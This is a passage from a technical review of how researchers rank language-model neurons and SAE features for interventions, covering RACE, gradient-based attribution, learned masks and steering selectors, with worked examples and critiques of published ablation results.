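However, standardising the activations first can undo this. Suppose all three neurons average zero on the general prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for K and 0.001 for L. K's standardised responses then average 2, giving it a score of 14, while L's average 10, giving it a score of 158. Standardised responses measure strength relative to the neuron's usual variation, so L looks very strong even though it still writes almost nothing. This is reasonable for finding neurons that detect an entity, but it doesn't measure whether those neurons affect the output.

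Yona and colleagues applied the score to 200 well-known entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of them. They ranked neurons from all layers together, so the procedure did not restrict the result to early layers, but the score may favour them. In these examples, the prompts differ only in the words before the name. By the early layers, the model has had fewer chances to mix those words into the vector at the last token, so a neuron there can look consistent because its input barely changes. Comparing the standard deviation of z in each layer would show whether activations vary less across prompts in early layers than in later ones, as this explanation requires.

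A neuron that detects only the token "Trump" would score just as well on these prompts as one that represents the person. Yona and colleagues therefore repeated the search with misspellings, acronyms and translations, and usually found the same neuron for the few entities they tried.

### RACE: measuring a neuron's share of the update

The scores so far use a neuron's activation and ignore its write vector. RACE, short for Residual Alignment for Consistency Estimation, starts from what the neuron adds to the residual stream. For each token, it takes the MLP's whole output, Δr = Σ aⱼwⱼ, and divides it by its length to get the direction of the update:

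d̂ = Δr / ‖Δr‖

It then measures how much of each neuron's write lies along that direction:

eⱼ = aⱼ × (wⱼ · d̂)

This number is the neuron's evidence for that token. It is positive if the neuron's write supports the update, negative if the write opposes the update, and zero if the two are perpendicular. The evidence from all the neurons sums to the length of the update, so each value is one neuron's share of that length. RACE scores attention output channels in the same way.

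In the toy model of the first section, neurons A, B and C wrote (1, 0), (2, −2) and (0, 3), which add up to an update of (3, 1). This update has length 3.16 and direction (0.95, 0.32). The evidence is 0.95 for A, 1.26 for B and 0.95 for C, which add up to the update's length of 3.16.

This partly fixes a problem with ranking by activation size, which can rank two neurons highly even when their large writes cancel. If the writes are perpendicular to the update, both neurons now get zero. Otherwise, one gets positive evidence and the other gets an equal amount of negative evidence, so the first may still rank highly even though the pair has no net effect.

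Another limitation is that neuron C gets the same evidence as A, even though A raises the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" and C lowers it. The evidence measures whether a neuron contributes to whatever its layer writes, not whether it helps produce a particular answer.

*RACE* deliberately measures each write against its layer's own update rather than a direction in the output, such as the one that favours "Paris". It argues that an output direction would favour late layers, whose writes are closest to the form the output needs. An early neuron may supply information that later layers still have to convert into an answer. A write that seems to favour the right answer may also disappear, since an earlier study found that later parts of a four-layer model erased directions written by earlier ones. These are good reasons not to trust output directions in early layers, but they don't show that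 a layer's own update is a better guide to behaviour, which *RACE* uses ablation tests to check.

RACE records the evidence at every token a model generates while answering a set of questions. With Qwen3-4B, 378 Python tasks gave 98,560 values per neuron and 500 maths problems gave 705,426. These values don't all have to be stored, because the later steps need only their number, their mean and the sum of their squared distances from the mean. The projection adds about 63% to the computation of a forward pass. In the same test, two gradient-based methods for estimating effects added about 144 times the computation of a forward pass.

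### RACE: subtracting a margin of uncertainty

RACE next treats a neuron's evidence values as random draws from a bell curve with an unknown mean and variance. It starts from a prior, an assumption about the mean and variance made before seeing any data, and updates it with the recorded values. The prior is a Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution, which makes the update simple arithmetic.

The prior has four settings. By default, μ₀ = 0 is the initial guess for the mean, and λ₀ = 1 gives that guess the weight of one observation. The other two, α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 1, describe the initial guess about the variance. After n values with mean ē and sum of squared distances SS, the settings become:

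- λₙ = λ₀ + n
- αₙ = α₀ + n/2
- μₙ = (λ₀μ₀ + nē) / λₙ
- βₙ = β₀ + SS/2 + λ₀n(ē − μ₀)² / (2λₙ)

The uncertainty about the mean is σ = √(βₙ / (αₙλₙ)). RACE subtracts a multiple of this from the updated mean:

score = μₙ − q × σ

The multiplier q is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with 2αₙ degrees of freedom. Under the model, the neuron's true mean has a 95% chance of being above this lower bound. If the bound is negative, the neuron scores zero.

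Suppose the responses of J, K and L are evidence values. With six values, λₙ = 7, αₙ = 4 and q = 1.86. For K, the updated mean is 6/7 = 0.857, and βₙ is 1 + 0.05 + 6/14 = 1.479. The uncertainty is √(1.479/28) = 0.230, so the margin is 1.86 × 0.230 = 0.427, and the score is 0.857 − 0.427 = 0.43.

| Quantity | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, ē | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| Sum of squared distances, SS | 120 | 0.10 | 0.000002 |
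| Updated mean, μₙ | 1.714 | 0.857 | 0.009 |
| βₙ | 62.71 | 1.479 | 1.000 |
| Uncertainty, σ | 1.497 | 0.230 | 0.189 |
| Margin, q × σ | 2.783 | 0.427 | 0.351 |
| Lower bound | −1.07 | 0.43 | −0.34 |
| Score | 0 | **0.43** | 0 |

Only K gets a positive score. J's margin is large because its values vary so much. L's values barely vary, so almost all of its margin comes from the prior.

L's score therefore depends on how large its evidence is relative to β₀, which is measured in squared units of evidence. If we lower β₀ to one millionth, L's bound becomes positive, at 0.006. If we raise β₀ above about 5.5, K scores zero too, and no neuron is left. The same happens if we keep β₀ at 1 and divide every value by ten. When there are few observations, the default prior sets a hidden threshold on the size of the evidence. Since writes tend to grow with depth, neurons in early layers are more likely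 to fall below it.

*RACE* attributes its protection against weak but regular neurons to this prior. In the example, however, most of the protection comes from subtracting uncertainty instead of dividing by variation. With β₀ at one millionth, K scores 0.61 and L still scores only 0.006, because subtracting a margin can never raise a neuron's score above its updated mean. The prior determines only whether L scores zero or close to it.

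### More data brings back the mean

This example uses six values, but RACE uses many thousands. The next table shows what happens to the scores as the same six values recur in the same proportions.

| Number of values | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | **0.43** | 0 |
| 60 | **1.02** | 0.93 | 0 |
| 600 | **1.70** | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 98,560 | **1.98** | 1.00 | 0.010 |

With 60 values, J has overtaken K, and with as many values as RACE recorded for the Python tasks, the scores are almost equal to the means. J is as inconsistent as before, but we now have enough data to be confident that its mean is close to 2.

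*RACE* defines consistency partly as low variation across observations, but with 98,560 tokens its score hardly penalises variation. Its margin measures uncertainty about the mean, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, whereas a neuron's variation from one token to the next doesn't shrink as data accumulates. A neuron that responded equally strongly on just 270 of the tokens, and not at all on the rest, would lose only about a tenth of its score.

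The calculation wrongly treats tokens from the same answer as independent. But even if each of the 378 Python tasks counted as a single observation, J would score 1.6 and still rank above K.

This fits several results in *RACE*. The selected top 1% of neurons stayed almost the same when the researchers varied the prior settings over wide ranges, as we'd expect if the prior had little influence left. With only ten questions, a stricter confidence level reduced the share of neurons with positive scores from 82% to 62% but didn't displace the top ones. In the suppression tests on MLP neurons, ranking by the plain mean of the same evidence usually came fairly close to the full method. RACE may therefore differ from ranking by size mainly in its projection onto the layer's update, rather than in how it treats uncertainty.

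A researcher who wants to penalise variation at any sample size could subtract the standard deviation itself. J would then score −2.90, K 0.86 and L 0.009, however many times the values recurred. But it isn't clear that variation between tokens is always a fault. A neuron that responds to every closing bracket in Python and to nothing else would be penalised for varying across tokens, even though it responds consistently to brackets.

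Whether a unit counts as consistent depends on what counts as an observation. Yona and colleagues compare the same position in every prompt, so a neuron varies when its response to the same name depends on the surrounding words. RACE compares all generated tokens, which groups inconsistent neurons with specialised ones. Its developers also tried recording only the first generated token of each answer. Suppressing the neurons selected this way damaged coding far less, but either the position of the tokens or their much smaller number could explain the difference.

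### Consistent units are often generic

A neuron that responds reliably to code may respond just as reliably to everything else. Scores that use only target inputs cannot detect this. To measure how common it is, the RACE paper selected the top 1% of units in each layer of Qwen3-4B separately for maths, code and Wikipedia text, then divided the number of units on all three lists by the number on at least one. The result was 8.5% for MLP neurons and 26.4% for attention channels.

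Although the overlap is only 8.5%, the shared neurons may be among those that matter most. When the researchers zeroed the five top-ranked MLP neurons for code in each layer, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, rose more on Wikipedia (741%) than on code (264%). Doing the same with the top neurons for maths also raised perplexity more on Wikipedia (59%) than on maths (35%).

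To deal with this, RACE scores all the neurons a second time on a reference corpus and lists the top ones in each layer. It then goes down the target ranking, skipping the listed neurons, until it has the required number from each layer. It takes the same number from every layer because scores tend to rise with depth, so a single ranking for the whole model would select mostly neurons from late layers.

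The filter worked well for MLP neurons when Wikipedia text was the reference. Zeroing the top 1% of neurons for code, about 97 per layer, raised perplexity by 77% on code and only 3% on Wikipedia. So RACE can find neurons that matter much more for code than for prose, but only by comparing the two.

The filter can only remove generic units that show up on the reference corpus. Intervening on the same 97 neurons per layer also raised perplexity on maths by 24%, which suggests that some of them support something code and maths share but Wikipedia text rarely requires. Adding maths to the reference would probably remove some of these neurons, but it could also remove neurons that coding depends on. For attention channels, the filter may already be removing too much. More of them appear on all three lists, and the channels that remained after filtering had only weak effects specific to code or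 maths. *RACE* suggests that attention channels do more general work, in which case excluding the generic ones leaves little to control.

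## Ranking units by their effect on the output

Effect-based scores measure or estimate how much the output would change if a unit's activation changed. They reflect whether later layers use what the unit writes, which activation size and consistency don't show.

Directly measuring each unit's effect on the output requires a separate run with that unit altered, which means 350,208 runs on a single prompt for the MLP neurons of Qwen3-4B. Most methods that select units by their effect therefore estimate it.

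### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Let m(a) be the output measure as a function of one neuron's activation a, for a fixed input. The gradient g is the slope of m at the neuron's actual activation. If we treat the curve as a straight line with that slope, moving the activation to a new value a′ gives

m(a′) ≈ m(a) + g × (a′ − a)

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. The largest term it omits is usually half the curvature times (a′ − a)², so doubling the change roughly quadruples the error. Its advantage is that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds g for every unit in a single backward pass.

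Two common scores follow from the formula. Zero ablation sets a′ to 0, so the predicted change in the output is −g × a. Gradient times activation, g × a, therefore estimates how much the neuron adds to the output. For mean ablation or patching, the predicted change is gradient times activation difference, g × (a′ − a). Nearly constant neurons like those Yavuz found can have a high gradient times activation but a gradient times activation difference close to zero.

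In the toy model, neuron B has an activation of 2 and raises the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" by 2 for each unit of activation. Its gradient times activation is 4, and zeroing it lowers the margin by exactly 4 because nothing nonlinear comes between the neuron and the margin. The estimate becomes inexact if we measure the probability of "Paris" instead. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only tokens, this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). At a margin of 2, the probability is 0.881 and its slope with respect to B's activation is 0.21.

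| Change to neuron B | Change in activation | Estimated probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | +0.1 | 0.902 | 0.900 |
| Mean ablation | −0.2 | 0.839 | 0.832 |
| Zero ablation | −2 | 0.461 | 0.119 |
| Doubling | +2 | 1.301 | 0.998 |

The estimate works well for the two small changes. For zero ablation, it predicts a fall of 0.42 when the real fall is 0.76, and for doubling it gives an impossible probability.

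The error can also make a ranking miss important neurons. Suppose B's activation is 4, so the margin is 6 and the probability of "Paris" is 0.998. The probability curve is almost flat there, so gradient times activation is only 0.02, although zeroing B would lower the probability by 0.88. A researcher who directly tests only the neurons with the highest estimates would not test B. Estimating the effect on the margin instead of the probability solves the problem here, but nonlinear functions in a real model's later layers can flatten the response in the same way.

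### Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Integrated gradients reduce this error by computing the slope at several points between a baseline, often zero, and the actual activation. The score is the average slope times the total change. For B's original activation of 2, the slopes at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 0.298, 0.470, 0.470 and 0.298. Their average is 0.384, which gives an effect of 0.768, close to the true 0.762. However, when a researcher moves all the units in a layer together to save computation, the scores divide up the joint change, and a unit's share can differ from the effect of changing that unit alone.

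Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing it at each sum in proportion to what each term contributed. In the toy model, neurons A, B and C contribute 1, 4 and −3 to the margin of 2, so those are their relevance scores. Gradient times activation gives the same numbers here, but the methods differ at nonlinear functions, where relevance propagation follows fixed rules instead of using the slope. A common rule passes relevance through unchanged, even where the slope is zero. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, adds rules for attention. The formula doesn't include the new value a′, so a relevance score doesn't predict the result of any particular intervention.

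Each of these scores applies to one input and one output, so ranking units for a whole domain requires averaging. For its comparisons, *RACE* sets negative gradient-times-activation and AttnLRP scores to zero before averaging over tokens. A neuron whose score alternates between +5 and −5 then averages 2.5, instead of the zero an ordinary average would give, and ranks above a neuron that scores 2 every time.

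### How straight the response is in real models

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured response curves directly. They gave seven models factual questions with one-token answers, shifted randomly chosen neurons one at a time by up to 10 in either direction, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. The slope of the best-fitting line through these results is the neuron's empirical gradient.

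A neuron counted as linear if its shifts, up to a size of 2, had an absolute correlation of at least 0.95 with the resulting changes in probability. In six of the models, including Llama 2 7B and 70B, 92% to 97% of neurons were linear, but in Qwen2.5-7B only 65% were. The correlation weakened over wider ranges of shifts. About half the neurons raised the probability of the correct answer when shifted upwards and half lowered it, so a selector that keeps only positive effects leaves out the neurons that could raise it when shifted downwards.

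When Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga tested the neurons with the largest gradients in four of the models, 88% to 96% still had a linear effect on the output. Researchers want to select neurons like these because they move the output more. The result also counts against one explanation for the linearity, which is that a single neuron in a large model barely moves the output, and any smooth curve looks straight close up.

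A correlation of 0.95 is a fairly lenient standard for linearity. Suppose a neuron's slope rises steadily from zero at a shift of −2 to twice its middle value at +2. The correlation is 0.97, so the neuron counts as linear, but an estimate using the slope at the middle of the range predicts a fall at −2 that is twice the real one.

Ordinary gradients also matched the empirical ones much better in size than in sign. The average correlation was 0.96 between their absolute values but −0.43 between their signed values. The proposed correction, NeurGrad, multiplies the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation. This is puzzling because a gradient should already have the right sign for a small addition to an activation. The correction would make sense if a positive shift moved activations away from zero, making negative activations more negative. In Llama 2 7B, NeurGrad's correlation with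 the measured slopes was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for integrated gradients and 0.30 for the uncorrected gradient.

Adding up single-neuron estimates introduces another error, because changing one neuron can alter the effect of another. Suppose the output is the product of two activations, both equal to 1. The output is linear in each one when the other is held fixed, with a slope of 1. Raising both to 2 adds 3 to the output, whereas the two separate estimates add up to 2.

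Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga tested how well summed gradients predict the effect of shifting many neurons at once. They shifted between one and 4,096 random neurons in BERT-base and Llama 2 7B, moving each in the direction that should favour the correct answer. With shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as the number of neurons grew, but was still at least 0.7 with 4,096. With shifts of up to 2, it was only a little above 0.5 in Llama 2 7B. Summed gradients can therefore give a rough forecast for a large set, but a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation in the result.

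### Learning which units to change

Since the effects of units don't just add up, the best set of four units may not be the four with the highest individual scores. Testing every set is impractical, because even 1,300 units form about 118 billion sets of four. Learned selection searches for a set by training a mask with one number per unit, which is 1 if the intervention replaces that unit's activation and 0 if it doesn't.

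De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, applied this to an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads a sentence one word at a time. For unit i, the new activation is

ĥᵢ = (1 − mᵢ)hᵢ + mᵢbᵢ

where hᵢ is the original activation, mᵢ is the mask and bᵢ is a replacement value that training also learns. In one task, the goal was to make the model prefer "admires" where it had preferred "admire", or the reverse. Training minimised the probability of the original verb form divided by that of the other form, with a penalty for changing too many units and another for disturbing predictions elsewhere in the sentence.

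A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, because a small change to a weight can't move a unit into or out of the selected set. De Cao and colleagues therefore sampled each mask value during training from a distribution between 0 and 1 that often gives exactly 0 or 1. Training could then gradually adjust the probability of selecting each unit.

Changing an average of five of the 1,300 units at the subject of the sentence reversed the model's preference in 89% of cases. Intervening at every word before the verb took only 3.3 units on average and succeeded in 99% of cases, but it disturbed other predictions more. A second task, switching the pronoun for a person in a given profession between "he" and "she", had similar success.

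These results show that a few units are enough to control the choice, but not that the model normally uses them in this way. Two of the learned replacement values were −1, the lowest value an LSTM unit can approach, so the intervention may push units well outside their usual range. The penalty on size can also exclude units that matter. An earlier study identified two units that track whether the subject is singular or plural. Over 25 runs, the mask included one of them every time but the other in only 44% of runs, presumably because different units could do the same job.

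### Input and output scores for SAE features

Researchers often choose an SAE feature for steering by reading the texts that activate it most. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this method finds features that detect a concept in the input but may be poor at producing it in the output. They propose separate scores for detecting and producing a concept.

Both scores start with the 20 tokens whose logits the feature's direction would raise most if the model's output matrix read it directly. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature by ten times the largest feature activation on that prompt. They then take the listed token that now ranks highest and calculate

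output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The models in this study, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, have vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any token with an appreciable probability. In practice, the output score is the probability of the most likely listed token.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features per layer. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while in the last third the pattern reversed. Few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 activated on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Steering with it had little useful effect until it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Steering with a feature in layer 22 that had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair.

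Output scores were tested as a selector by counting how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each steered text of up to 20 tokens. The count averaged between 0.5 and 0.6 across all features, and between 1.1 and 1.4 across features with output scores above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of the improvement from selecting by output score is expected, because the score and the test use the same list of tokens.

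AxBench, a steering benchmark, avoids this problem by having another language model judge whether a text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. It combines the three ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

| SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's published score | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

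The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores, but selection multiplied the score from the paper's own run on all features by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. Selection raises the average by dropping features, along with the concepts they represent, without making any single feature steer better. The resulting scores are hard to compare with other methods' published scores, which cover all the concepts, including those for which the SAE had no good feature.

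In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) independently found that selecting features by output score raised AxBench scores by 71% to 80% across 90 SAEs on three models. They also proposed a selector that doesn't need a list of expected tokens. It raises a feature and measures how much the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens changes, regardless of whether the model became more or less certain.

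The results table shows this second selector beating the output score by 41%, 37% and 13% in the three models, although the abstract gives an average of 52.5%. The comparison may also favour the second selector, because Wang and colleagues divided the features into tiers, tested how well each tier steered and kept the best one for each SAE. Both selectors still did much better than using every feature, which is good evidence that a quick test of a feature's effect helps predict how useful it is for steering.

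### Requiring both selectivity and effect

A feature can have a large effect on the output without being specific to the target behavior. For example, a feature that disrupts English might raise the probability of Hindi tokens even if it has nothing to do with Hindi. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude such features in Neural FOXP2, a method for making Llama 3 8B use Hindi or Spanish by default.

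Their score multiplies a feature's selectivity by its lift. Selectivity, a variant of Cohen's d, is the difference between the feature's mean activations on Hindi prompts and on English prompts with the same meaning, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. To measure lift, the researchers add a small amount to the feature on prompts that don't specify a language, and measure how much the total probability of Hindi tokens rises relative to English ones over the first three generated tokens. They divide this rise by the size of the addition and take the median over three sizes. They set negative values of selectivity or lift to zero.

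| Imaginary feature | Selectivity | Lift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to Hindi, hardly affects the output | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Affects the output, hardly responds to Hindi | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Does both moderately | 1 | 0.2 | **0.20** |

As written, the formula for lift wrongly counts the SAE's reconstruction error towards every feature's effect, because it compares a run that uses the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream with an unaltered run. Dividing by the amount added magnifies this error when that amount is small. Using the reconstruction in both runs would solve the problem.

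Without steering, the probability of Hindi tokens minus that of English tokens was −0.55. Steering the selected features raised it to −0.01, while steering the same number of random features raised it only to −0.49. The full method, which also restricts the change to a few common directions, raised it to 0.30. Saha and colleagues report better performance on Hindi and Spanish tasks, but in their main comparison the task score fell by 0.01. That comparison also doesn't test features chosen by selectivity alone or by lift alone, so we can't tell whether combining the two helps. Lift alone would be the stronger baseline, because it uses the same measure as the final test.

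### What the scores cost

The cost of an effect-based score depends mostly on whether one computation covers all the units.

| Method | Computation for one input and one output |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation, or relevance propagation | One forward and one backward pass for all units |
| Integrated gradients | One forward and one backward pass per point on the path |
| Direct measurement, including the SAE output score | One forward pass per unit |
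| Learned mask | Repeated forward and backward passes over a training set |

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga found that integrated gradients took 19.3 seconds on Llama 2 7B, about 130 times as long as the 0.15 seconds for an ordinary gradient. De Cao and colleagues trained a mask in half an hour on their much smaller LSTM, while a standard reinforcement-learning method took at least 3.6 hours and selected more units.

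*RACE* reports a much larger overhead, 144-fold, for gradient times activation and AttnLRP, but this figure depends on the set-up. The test used a 64-token prompt and 16 generated tokens. The reference figure of 130 billion operations is about what a 4-billion-parameter model needs to process 16 tokens, so it seems to leave out most of the computation for the prompt.

The gradient figure is consistent with running a separate forward and backward pass for each generated token, over all the text up to that point. That text averages about 72 tokens, and a backward pass that skips the weight gradients takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so each generated token takes 2 × 72 = 144 times as much compute as in the reference. If this reconstruction is right, the ratio mostly reflects the length of the text and would be higher for longer prompts. For a multiple-choice question with a one-token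 answer, gradient attribution would take about twice as much compute as a forward pass over the question.

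## Tests of the rankings against each other

Every selector described so far finds some units that change a model's output. To learn which one finds better units, a researcher has to use each selector to pick the same number of units, intervene on each set in the same way, and compare the results. Several recent studies have done this, and how much we can conclude from them depends on their controls.

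### What a fair comparison needs

Early comparisons often involved no intervention. A researcher trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as grammatical number from the activations, and ranked neurons by how much the probe relied on them. The researcher then judged the ranking by how well the same probe predicted the property from the top neurons alone. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the result depends on the quality of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. They also showed that the information neurons encode differs from the information the model uses, which is a good reason to compare rankings by intervening.

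Interventions need controls too. If a researcher chooses neurons for their effect on ten questions, some will be selected by chance, so their effect should be measured on new questions. Zeroing almost any neurons in a sensitive layer can do damage, so the comparison group should have as many random neurons in each layer as the selected group. Random neurons also tend to have smaller activations than selected ones, so another comparison group should match the selected neurons in activation size. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values on other inputs shows whether the output depends on anything specific to the original input.

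Yavuz's capital-city experiment shows how convincing a group of neurons can look without that last control. As the first section described, zeroing his 12 neurons had a much larger effect than zeroing random ones, but replacing their activations with values from other capital questions made no difference. The neurons had also passed other tests. Zeroing them cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions, close to the original 27%. Their individual effects added up almost perfectly, and when he tested every subset of the 12 on rephrased questions, the subsets ranked in nearly the same order as before.

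The same neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the two options. This could have raised suspicion earlier, because a neuron that matters equally for Paris and Stockholm probably doesn't encode the name of a capital.

Yavuz used only one random group per question. That is enough to show that random neurons don't usually cut the margin by 27%, but not to estimate how often a random group would come close.

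### Suppressing neurons for code and maths

*RACE* compares seven rankings by zeroing the top neurons in each. One is RACE's own ranking. The others rank neurons by the plain mean of the evidence RACE uses, that mean divided by its standard deviation, how reliably negative the evidence is, mean absolute activation, gradient times activation, and AttnLRP, the version of relevance propagation for transformers.

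The researchers ranked neurons on MBPP+ (378 Python tasks) or MATH-500 (500 maths problems). They then measured the damage on that benchmark and on a second one from the same field, HumanEval+ (164 Python tasks) for code or AMC (134 competition problems) for maths. To measure unintended damage, they used the other field's benchmarks and two tests of general knowledge, MMLU-Redux and GPQA.

They summarised each result with a specificity index:

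index = ln(T / (G + 0.01))

T is the average proportional fall in accuracy on the target field, and G is the average fall on everything else. A rise in accuracy counts as no change, and a negative index counts as zero. When RACE chose five MLP neurons per layer for code in Qwen3-4B, T was 0.548 and G was 0.020, so the index was ln(0.548 / 0.030) = 2.91. T was about 18 times as large as G after adding the constant 0.01 to G.

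The next table gives the index for MLP neurons. "Filtered" means the researchers first removed the neurons that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text. They did not run the two gradient-based rankings on OLMo-3.1-32B, a larger open model.

| Ranking | Qwen, code, 5 per layer | Qwen, code, filtered 1% | Qwen, maths, 5 per layer | Qwen, maths, filtered 1% | OLMo, maths, filtered 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
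| RACE | **2.91** | **2.65** | **2.93** | **1.76** | **1.65** |
| Mean evidence | 2.79 | 2.26 | 2.47 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Mean absolute activation | 2.22 | 2.22 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.47 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.04 | 1.29 | 0.46 | 1.46 | – |
| AttnLRP | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.78 | – |
| Most negative evidence | 0.54 | 1.04 | 2.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ÷ standard deviation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RACE has the highest index in all five tests. In OLMo, suppressing RACE's top 1% of neurons lowered accuracy from 86% to 57% on MATH-500 and from 80% to 14% on AMC. Accuracy fell by nine points on GPQA and by only two on MMLU-Redux. Suppressing 5% of the neurons in each layer gave RACE an index of 1.73, compared with 1.50 for both mean evidence and mean absolute activation.

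A ranking can have a low index and still find important neurons. Zeroing the five neurons per layer with the highest gradient times activation for code lowered the MATH-500 score from 94% to 2% and the MMLU-Redux score from 81% to 15%. These neurons have large effects that aren't specific to code. A researcher looking for the neurons the model most depends on would prefer this ranking to RACE.

RACE's advantage applies only to MLP neurons, at least in these models. With five attention channels per layer and no filter, AttnLRP scored 2.00 on code, the mean divided by the standard deviation scored 1.71, and RACE scored 1.62. The mean divided by the standard deviation had scored zero in all five MLP tests in the table. After filtering, RACE had the highest index for code, but only 0.29. For maths, mean absolute activation scored 1.28 and RACE 0.32. None of the rankings found attention channels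 specific to maths in OLMo.

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B, where zeroing 50 MLP neurons per layer chosen by RACE lowered MATH-500 from 50% to 9% and MMLU-Redux from 73% to 70%. They compared this only with zeroing the neurons with the most negative evidence, which had almost no effect on maths.

*RACE* includes no tests with random neurons, and all its interventions set activations to zero, so the problem Yavuz found could also affect its results. A neuron with a steady activation can have high mean evidence because it adds nearly the same vector to every update, and zeroing it would remove that near-constant vector. The filter probably removes neurons that are equally steady on Wikipedia text, but not those that are steady only while the model writes code. Repeating the tests with mean ablation would show how much of the damage comes from zeroing such neurons.

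### How much penalising variance helps

*RACE* attributes its lead over the plain mean to the margin of uncertainty it subtracts from each neuron's score. With as many tokens as RACE recorded, this margin is only 0.5% of the neuron's standard deviation for code and 0.2% for maths. A margin this small can reverse the order of two neurons only if their means are extremely close, so the two rankings should produce almost the same selection of neurons.

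Some of the lead may therefore be noise. With five neurons per layer for code, RACE scored 2.91 and the plain mean 2.79, but two more wrong answers per run on GPQA's 198 questions would have put RACE behind. With the filter, RACE led by 2.65 to 2.26. This gap comes from AMC, where accuracy was 75% after suppressing RACE's neurons and 63% after suppressing those with the highest mean. If both accuracies had been 63%, the indices would have been almost identical.

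GPQA rose from 45% to 53% when RACE's filtered code neurons were suppressed, and to 55% with the plain mean, which also suggests noise. It's hard to see why disabling neurons for code would make a model better at science. The index doesn't show these rises because it counts each one as zero.

RACE beat the plain mean in all five tests, but the tests share models and benchmarks, so this is weaker evidence against chance than five independent wins would be. The simplest check would be to count how many neurons the two rankings have in common. If nearly all of them are the same, we can't learn much about penalising variance from the difference in the index.

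Dividing by the standard deviation is a much stronger penalty, and it scored zero in all five tests. Its only score above zero for maths neurons in OLMo was 0.20, when the researchers suppressed 5% of each layer. It probably did badly because it can favour neurons whose responses are tiny but hardly vary, which is why neuron L ranked first in the section on consistency. *RACE* doesn't test any penalty between this one and the nearly absent one that did well, such as subtracting the standard deviation itself.

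Comparing mean evidence with mean absolute activation gives a clearer result. Mean evidence, which takes account of where a neuron writes and whether it supports the layer's update, had the higher index in four of the five tests. The gap was largest for maths in Qwen, at 2.47 to 0 without the filter. Some of mean evidence's advantage could come from the length of the write vector alone, which activation ignores. Write size would have been a useful extra baseline because it includes that length but not the direction.

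### The fall to zero on HumanEval+

In the result of 2.91 for code, suppressing the top five neurons per layer lowered accuracy on HumanEval+ from 84% to 0%, but accuracy on MBPP+, the benchmark used to choose the neurons, fell only from 82% to 74%. Both benchmarks ask for short Python functions, so if the model had lost the ability to write Python, it should have failed both.

HumanEval+ accuracy also fell to 0% with the mean evidence ranking and to 4% with the mean absolute activation ranking, although the latter barely changed MBPP+ accuracy. Since HumanEval+ makes up half of the target score, it largely determines the order of the rankings. Recalculating the index from the published accuracies without HumanEval+ puts a different ranking first.

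| Ranking of MLP neurons | Published index | Index without HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | **2.91** | 1.17 |
| Mean evidence | 2.79 | 0.96 |
| Mean absolute activation | 2.22 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 1.15 | **1.84** |
| Most negative evidence | 0.54 | 1.23 |

After *RACE* filtered out the neurons that also ranked highly on Wikipedia, suppressing the top 0.1% in each layer (about ten neurons, twice as many as before) left HumanEval+ at 83%. The collapse therefore came mostly from neurons that the filter removes. This fits the earlier finding that suppressing the unfiltered set raised perplexity more on Wikipedia text than on code.

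So the fall to zero seems to come from general-purpose neurons, which was not apparent from the general benchmarks because their scores hardly moved. It is unclear why HumanEval+ was so vulnerable, but its format may be the reason, since each task gives the opening lines of a function. If the damaged model makes the same formatting mistake every time, it will fail every task, however well it can write Python. Reading the failed answers would show whether this happened.

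The filtered test is much better evidence that RACE can find neurons for code, because scores on both benchmarks fall together as more neurons are suppressed.

| MLP neurons suppressed per layer, after filtering | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 84% |
| 0.10% | 76% | 83% |
| 0.25% | 64% | 76% |
| 0.50% | 59% | 40% |
| 0.75% | 34% | 23% |
| 1.00% | 3% | 1% |

The result also holds with a different reference text. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with 10,000 samples of ordinary web pages, no benchmark changed by more than about three points.

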